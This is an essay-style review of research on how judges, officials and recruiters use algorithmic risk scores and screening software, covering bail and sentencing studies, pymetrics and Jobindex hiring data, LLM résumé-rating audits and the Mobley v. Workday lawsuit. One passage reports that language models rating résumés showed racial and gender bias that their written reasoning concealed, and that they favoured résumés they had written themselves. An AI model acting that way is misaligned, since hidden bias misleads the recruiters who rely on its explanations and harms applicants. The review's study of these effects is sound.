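Whether a risk score's faults affect defendants depends on what judges do with it. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a pretrial risk score and giving them a recommendation when the score was low enough. The economist Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky with Virginia and argue that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

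Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a risk-score cut-off to help separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of the rest of the new law, which a before-and-after comparison alone can't do. Before June 2011, judges saw risk scores without any recommendation. Afterwards, they got a recommendation only for defendants below a sharp cut-off, according to the summary of the design in *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023). Defendants just above the cut-off went through the same courts in the same months as those just below it, so a change that occurred only in the lower group is probably due to the recommendation.

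Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in these marginal cases. Judges who would have been lenient with 30 of 100 such defendants, for example, would be lenient with about 40. The software's prediction about each defendant had not changed, but the added advice was enough to change what judges did (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, and can deflect some of it by pointing out that the official tool recommended release. This differs from automation bias because the judge may have known all along that the defendant was fairly safe, but not wanted to take the blame.

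The two Kentucky findings are reasonably consistent. A recommendation can strongly affect defendants near a cut-off while changing the overall release rate only slightly, especially if judges elsewhere ignore it or lose interest.

### Virginia: sentencing by risk

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The score for drug and property offenders was meant to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix (2023) describes it as a prediction of a new felony conviction within three years. According to *Judging Risk*, 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk in 2016. That score made them candidates for an alternative sentence, but the judge made the final decision.

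In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentences in response to the risk score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version, they compared offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative sentence, with near-identical offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative sentence received one.

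Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after the score was introduced. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low scores, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. They found no robust sign that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges imprison the right people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

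Age explains much of this. Offenders under 23 had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. If judges had fully followed the score, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their sentences by 53%. The actual increases were 4 points and 12%. Judges therefore avoided about three-quarters of each increase, but they also gave up much of the score's power to prevent crime.

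Across the state, there was no evidence that the score changed racial gaps in sentencing, although a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences remains possible. The gaps grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring White defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

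Virginia's guidelines used a separate risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if they wanted to be lenient, much the same mechanism that Albright proposes for Kentucky. They offer this as a guess, with some support from interviews in which many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

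### Which judges beat the score

Most of these studies don't show whether an individual override was a good one. A judge who detains more people than the software recommends may be worse at prediction or may just be stricter. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The two groups will be the same if she ranks defendants as the software does and only uses a different threshold. If she ranks them differently, the better ranking will produce the group with fewer missed court dates and new arrests.

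The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Judges released defendants in 54% of the cases where the software recommended detention, and detained them in 12% of the cases where it recommended release. Compared with following the score while releasing the same share of defendants, these overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The article's later version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, by Angelova and colleagues, reports the same 90% and 10%.

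These differences seem to reflect more than luck. When a judge's first batch of cases predicted a rate one point worse than the score's, the judge's rate in the second batch was about 0.7 points worse. But a court would struggle to identify the good judges and let only them overrule the software. Most estimates for individual judges are too noisy, and experience, sex, race, party, legal training and frequency of overrides didn't predict who would do well. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

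A more complex learned model, trained on the same inputs, would have outperformed 95% of the judges. The simple points system would have outperformed only slightly fewer, so the judges did poorly even compared with a simple method.

### People whom nobody released

Every comparison of this kind is missing some outcomes. If a judge detains someone whom the software would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done, so only mistaken releases can be identified. The 80 lowest-scoring defendants in the example above include some whom the judge kept in jail, so their record as a group is incomplete. In the mid-Atlantic city, more than half of all overrides were decisions to detain someone despite a recommendation of release, and none of these can be checked individually.

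The share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because no one knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. These bounds come from assuming that all of them would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by comparing judges who see similar people, since the court assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases approximate what would happen if everyone below it went free. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the people that judge released, then draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different cut-offs gives an estimate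 of how the software would have done at each judge's release rate.

The extended line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants together. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. That would mean only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so on average judges jailed safer people than they released. This may be true, but it is a surprising claim to base on an extended line. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true figure were two points higher, the rate among detained defendants would be about 21% and the judges would look better than chance.

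The finding that most judges do worse than a random choice is therefore rather fragile. It is firmer that most do worse than the score, because at low scores some judge generally released everyone, so there is less to extrapolate. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score.

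The same problem affects the other studies and the scores themselves. Stevenson and Doleac didn't try to measure reoffending among sex offenders, because most were still in prison when the data ended. The city's developers tested their software on defendants whom judges had released, so its accuracy for the kind of person judges usually detain is less certain. The Dutch benefits office could add randomly chosen claims to its examples to avoid learning only from suspicious ones, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to get better data.

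### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, decided at random which cases came with a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely studied pretrial tool that uses age and nine facts about criminal history. In half of the first hearings after an arrest, the court official who set bail saw the tool's scores and a recommendation. The official could release the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay, or require cash bail.

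Randomisation solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. About the same number in each half would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, and that unknown number cancels out when the halves are compared. If 560 of these people are released on a signature in the half with scores and 550 in the half without, the scores spared about ten of them from cash bail.

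In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this method on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. When the official hadn't seen the tool's recommendation, decisions differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the error was requiring cash bail from a harmless person or releasing someone who was arrested again.

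The full trial had the same result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, shows that officials responded to the scores. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, officials released 58% on a signature when they couldn't see the score and 45% when they could. But 28% of all defendants in the half with scores committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the half without, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial gaps didn't differ significantly either.

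Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations, that the tool didn't separate risky from safe defendants very well in Dane County and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay a small cash bail. Because the decision affected so few people's conduct, even excellent advice could barely have reduced crime. Excellent advice could still have kept harmless people out of jail, but the number of days defendants spent in jail didn't change, which suggests that the tool's advice didn't do that either.

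Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the tool would have done alone. Randomisation gives only a range for this, because no court ran without a human official. The range is narrow enough to be useful because when the tool and the official disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. In those cases the official had released the defendant, so the outcome is known. The tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more harmless people. The officials did better than the tool would have if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. At lower values, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also too harsh when given the same facts.

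This study and the mid-Atlantic one tested different things, which helps explain why their results look opposite. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the software at the same release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, which also depended on a strict threshold. A poor threshold can produce bad recommendations from a decent ranking, and the official in Dane County may have been correcting the threshold more than the ranking. The tool's weak predictions there probably also contributed to the difference.

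The researchers searched for a rule for when to show officials the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning for violence, and would prevent about one wrong decision in 100.

### Lack of information and other aims

The mid-Atlantic study only partly supports the explanation that judges override scores poorly because they know nothing useful beyond what the software knows. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the score and a group with a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode the score about equally often, and for seemingly similar defendants. The researchers then trained software to imitate each group using only the facts behind the score. The two imitations did about equally well, slightly worse than the score itself. But the better judges outperformed their imitation,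 and the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

Something outside the score's inputs seems to have helped the better judges and misled the others. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted much, and easier on people about whom a pretrial officer had raised a warning, though the warnings were predictive. They also overreacted to news. After a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, their release rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

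This evidence is partly circular. The researchers put judges in the better group because the people they released behaved well, so it isn't surprising that those judges also beat an imitation of their own decisions. What the better judges knew is also unclear. They lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the score, but their predictable use of everything the researchers could code from the reports explains only about 0.1 of a point. The rest could come from subtle judgement about details in the report, better choices of release conditions, or partly from luck. Giving every judge more information might therefore help a few and give the rest more to misread.

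The other explanation is that judges have goals besides accurate prediction. This clearly explains part of what happened in Virginia. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but still think prison is wrong for someone his age. Sentencing law lets her weigh culpability as well as risk, so it would be a mistake to count her decision as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac argue that, for this reason, earlier research probably overestimated judges' errors and the benefits of replacing them.

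Aims other than accurate prediction explain less of the judges' poor results in the mid-Atlantic city than in Virginia. Leniency to the young doesn't account for the bail judges' results as it does for those of Virginia's judges, because at least 74% of the bail judges did worse than the score in every subgroup by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge. A judge might also care more about violence than about missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. Nor were the weaker judges giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who predicted better also tended to treat White and non-White defendants of equal risk more equally. These tests can't exclude every private motive, such as sympathy for a defendant with small children.

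Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow the software's recommendations to detain defendants. Soon after the vote, they went back to overriding those recommendations as before. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so electoral pressure made judges follow the software more without noticeably improving their decisions.

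## Screening of job applicants

Job applicants with low scores may get no human review at all, whereas a bail judge sees every defendant, whatever the score. A recruiter may get 2,000 applications for one vacancy, and employers buy screening software largely so that nobody has to read them all. Recruiters using a Danish job portal could search beyond the software's list, and they chose a more gender-balanced group than the software did.

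The best-known failure in hiring is a résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. According to a 2018 Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin, an Amazon team began work in 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's staff noticed the problem by 2015. They made the software neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't use other proxies for sex. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. People familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Neither account shows how often recruiters noticed good applicants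 whom the tool had rated too low.

### Software trained on current staff

The data on pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games, are much better. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the research.

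Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model was therefore trained to identify people who played like the client's existing staff.

Suppose a bank supplies 60 analysts to train the model, and they play the games more cautiously than most people. Cautious applicants will then get higher scores, even if the bank's best analysts are the few who take risks. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to supply, so a bank that supplied only its best analysts would have had a better target than one that supplied whoever was available. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they couldn't test whether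 high scorers made good employees.

The software scored each application between 0 and 1 and recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or above. This threshold was fixed, whereas the Dutch benefits office adjusted its threshold to suit the number of staff available. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, of which the software would have recommended about 1,400. Some employers saw the recommended group divided into finer bands.

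### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have a standard test for whether a hiring procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. It compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets through. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact" if the difference is too large to put down to chance.

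To check for chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculate

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together. The difference counts as statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in size.

If the software recommends 55 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.73 and *z* is 2.1, so the position fails. If it recommends 22 of 40 White applicants and 16 of 40 Black applicants, the ratio is again 0.73, but *z* is only 1.3. The second position passes because a gap that size could easily arise by chance among so few applicants.

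Failing the test can be enough to start an investigation and can count as evidence in a lawsuit, but it doesn't make a procedure illegal. An employer may still be able to defend a procedure that serves a real business need. The rule also doesn't account for how good the applicants are.

### How pooling hid the disparity

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result, also for all applications combined.

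US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested positions one by one, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the failures that remain. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) failed after the correction, and another 54 failed at first but passed after it. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed after the correction.

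An invented example shows how a vendor can pass overall while some of its positions fail badly:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83 |

Combining the two jobs dilutes the disparity in the analyst job enough for the total to pass. If 250 of the Black applicants had applied for the analyst job and 750 for the warehouse job, the software would have recommended 75 and 525 of them. The total would then even have equaled the White rate, at 600 of 1,000, although Black applicants for the analyst job would still have been much less likely to be recommended than White ones.

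Smaller pools have the same problem. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions by occupation, the average ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. But in computing and mathematical jobs, where the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, one position in six failed.

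About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to the failing positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the software had recommended Black applicants at these positions as often as the most recommended group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications. The average gap at these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, five times the 5.8-point gap in the pooled figures.

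The disparity is a little surprising, because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers checked seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The games also contain no clues like a name or a women's college. The models may have avoided adverse impact among the people pymetrics tested them on but not among later applicants, though the data don't show whether this happened.

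About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their counts too low, because some affected applicants go uncounted and some positions have too few people to test. The missing data could also distort the rates if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The study also applies an American standard to many jobs that American law doesn't cover. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none. These limitations don't make the pooled figure any more reassuring. An auditor of a vendor has to test each position, but the guidance for New York City's hiring law appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

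### Rejected everywhere

When several employers use the same vendor, an applicant who does badly with one may do badly with the rest. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the software rejected 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison, and they also found far more people rejected for every position than would be expected by chance.

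Part of the reason is that twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once, perhaps because of a headache, was judged on that performance by every employer they applied to through pymetrics during that period. At least 42 models also served more than one employer, so applying to another employer that used the same model would lead to the same outcome.

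Some applicants may simply be weaker, and a good screener at each company would reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the extra rejections come from sharing a vendor.

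This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants vary, and employers would reject some of the same people even if each used a different vendor. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. Their data show that the rejections overlap, but not how much of the overlap the vendor caused.

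About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, and only 522 people applied to exactly ten. The 4% of this group who were rejected by all ten, a figure highlighted in the study's abstract, are therefore about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people.

Because the software always gives the same result for the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939, each of whom would have received at least 52 recommendations. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions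 had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant among those a recruiter might consider.

### What a recruiter can still correct

Bommasani and colleagues don't know what employers did with the recommendations. They assume that applicants who weren't recommended were very likely rejected, because nobody can review 2,404 applications by hand. This assumption seems right for large employers, though perhaps not for small ones. They cite research with fewer applications in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people ranked in the bottom half.

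Recruiters who read only the recommended applications can reject unsuitable applicants among them, but however careful they are, they can't catch the software's false negatives, the applicants it should have recommended but didn't. This is worse than at the hospital, where doctors saw their own patients and could have asked about one with a low score.

A fair-minded recruiter who interviews the same share of recommended applicants from each racial group passes on the software's disparity unchanged, as caseworkers do when they clear the same share of flagged benefit claims in every group. If the software recommends 55 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, she would have to choose 20% of the recommended White applicants and 27.5% of the recommended Black applicants to interview 11 from each group. She would need to know about the disparity to do this, and deliberately choosing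 by race could break the discrimination law she was trying to follow.

A recruiter can check for wrongly rejected applicants with little effort by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. If she reads 50 of 1,000 and thinks 5 deserved an interview, the software has probably turned away about 100 such people. This estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 220. But it is enough for an employer to see whether it has a serious problem, and the five applicants get an interview.

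### Recruiters who could search beyond the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, then contact about 23 of them. Since 2023, software has shown recruiters a list of 100 suggested candidates when they start on a vacancy. They can check the list or skip it, and either way they can still search the whole database and find people the software left out.

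In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers compared the results for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For each stage, they took everyone with a CV online that month and divided the share of the women who were selected by the share of the men who were. A ratio of 1 means women and men had equal chances of being selected, and a ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance.

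| Stage | Software's list alone | List skipped | List checked: people from the list | List checked: people found by later searches | List checked: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 suggestions | 0.642 | – | – | – | 0.659 |
| Top suggestions | 0.699 | – | – | – | 0.710 |
| CVs viewed | – | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| CVs clicked | – | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| People contacted | – | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

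"Top suggestions" are the first names on the list, as many as the recruiter contacted, so that row shows roughly what would have happened if the software had sent the messages itself. "Software's list alone" covers the lists for all jobs, whether or not anyone checked them.

Women did worst when the software chose alone, better when recruiters ignored it and searched for themselves, and best when recruiters checked the software's list and then went on searching. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the two methods has a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, and suggest that looking through the list somehow improves the searches that follow.

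This conclusion is shaky because recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked them and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies a ratio of around 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters selected anyone, compared with 0.041 in the final selections. Much of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters' judgment with the list could come from the kinds of jobs involved.

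The comparison within the checked jobs is more convincing. Messaging the top suggestions would have produced a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters picked from the same lists had a ratio of 0.791. Because the jobs and lists are the same, the recruiters' choices must explain the improvement.

How they managed it is less obvious, since Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Kaya and Bogers wonder whether recruiters were aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but the recruiters would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV. Another possibility is that the software was reproducing an old bias. Recruiters could see names and photos until September 2021, and the researchers suspect that the software learned from choices made in that period. A recruiter who now judges only skills and experience would undo some of that bias without thinking about gender.

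A ratio closer to 1 doesn't always mean fairer selection, because the ratios compare all the women and men in the database, not just those qualified for a given job. If most vacancies one month are for electricians, and most electricians are men, the ratio will be below 1 even if every choice is fair. Results varied by field. Recruiters were less likely to contact women than men for childcare jobs (a ratio of 0.73), where women have most of the CVs, but more likely to contact women for executive and board positions (1.39), where men have most of the CVs. Women were over-represented in only 13 of the 87 job categories.

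The extra balance doesn't seem to have reduced candidates' interest. People contacted about a job could reply that they were interested, and jobs with more balanced selections got very slightly more such replies. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired.

### Language models that rate résumés

An employer can now screen applicants by giving a general-purpose language model the job advert and the applications and asking for a ranking. It no longer needs data such as 50 employees' game results or ten years of résumés to build a screener. Auditors usually test these models by changing only the name on a résumé and checking whether the score changes.

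In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Unlike Amazon's tool, the models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but they gave Black men lower scores. These differences would change the chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points.

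Whether a two-point gap in selection rates fails the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96, which passes. If it selects 7% and 5%, the ratio is 0.71, which fails.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate, which had seemed to work in simple tests, stopped working when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because models could infer race from details such as the college a candidate attended. The models'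 written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so a recruiter who read the explanation for every score would not have detected it.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a newer bias, unrelated to race or sex, in which language models favor résumés they wrote themselves. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

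All these audits tested models that their makers have since replaced, so an employer can't assume that its current model is biased in the same direction or by the same amount. The audits also disagree with each other, which is a reason to test the model an employer uses with its instructions for each position. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data or an underlying model, so buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee an applicant independent chances.

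What recruiters do when a model's advice is biased is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments with deliberately biased advice.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over hiring software depends partly on whether the software or a person rejected the applicants. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability, but no court has decided whether it does.

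Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. Four other people over 40 joined his lawsuit, each saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs and been rejected almost every time. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the plaintiffs say that many rejections came quickly, some at hours when nobody was likely to be at work. Workday denies these allegations, and ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* takes its title from the company's response.

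In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of a larger group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The order's only immediate effect was to allow notices inviting these people to join. At this stage the plaintiffs needed plausible allegations, not proof, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar".

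Workday had argued that nobody could belong to such a group, because its software doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. The judge pointed to the company's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advert and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Even if the software can't reject anyone by itself, she wrote, Mobley's broader theory is that it takes part in the decision.

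She did accept that if an employer chooses its own criteria and the software only applies them, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. She left open what counts as a recommendation, whether the software works the same way for all employers, and whether it puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools include pymetrics and learn only from an employer's existing staff. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that the feature in question only connects employers with other companies' software. The pymetrics study can't settle this dispute. It found racial disparities in pymetrics's own recommendations, but didn't test for age disparities or examine Candidate Skills Match.

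The plaintiffs have since won several procedural rulings. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge let the claims under California law proceed in June 2026, and in July refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows job applicants to bring this kind of age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. One was a motion to undo the 2025 order on the age claim, and the other opposed the plaintiffs' motion to sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes both filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says the wider classes, for race, sex, age and disability, could include millions of people. The company says it only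 supplies software and didn't make any of the disputed decisions. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, the plaintiffs still lack the most important part of an age discrimination case. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair reason to doubt that the software explains any one person's long run of failures. But it doesn't settle whether the features harm older people, because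 most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing, with or without software. Settling that would require comparing how often older and younger applicants got through at employers that had switched on the features and at those that hadn't.

The pymetrics results complicate the choice between pooled and separate figures for both sides in the Workday case. The plaintiffs want the court to treat Workday's software as one policy with one overall effect, and in 2025 the judge said that statistics for the whole group could prove such an effect even if some employers showed none. But at pymetrics, the overall figures looked fine and disparities appeared only in separate positions. Workday wants the court to look at each job separately, but a serious disparity would be easiest to find that way.

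Both sides could be partly right about who made the decisions. Recruiters may have issued every rejection without opening most of the applications marked "low". The employers' records might settle this if they show how many applications someone opened before rejecting them, and how long they spent on each, for each result the software gave. If recruiters opened "low" applications about as often as "strong" ones, Workday's account would be much more plausible. The judge is due to hear the plaintiffs' motion and Workday's on 9 March 2027.

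## Experiments that give reviewers biased or wrong recommendations

In hiring, bail and child protection, researchers mostly had to find the software's faults after the fact. In an experiment, they can deliberately give some reviewers faulty recommendations and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who didn't see them. The results vary a lot. In one hiring experiment, people copied a biased AI almost exactly, while in another they mostly ignored the AI's advice, whether it was biased or not.

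### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the second experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In early 2023 the researchers recruited about 500 members of the public in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

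The researchers then trained software to predict who would be in the top 30% at each task. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It was also more accurate, at about 92% compared with 85% for the fair version.

That summer, 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Both AIs gave every applicant an overall grade, from two minuses to two pluses, and a grade for each fact they used. Someone with the generic AI could therefore see that a man had received two pluses for being a man.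 The researchers also told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the group with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair. But they didn't follow either one much. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant about 55% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

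Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women. Between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike, they chose the woman about 54% of the time. Between a German and an Italian, they chose the Italian about 47% of the time, which could be chance. But they had a statistically significant preference for people from their own country. The estimates imply that Germans chose the Italian about 44% of the time and Italians about 51%.

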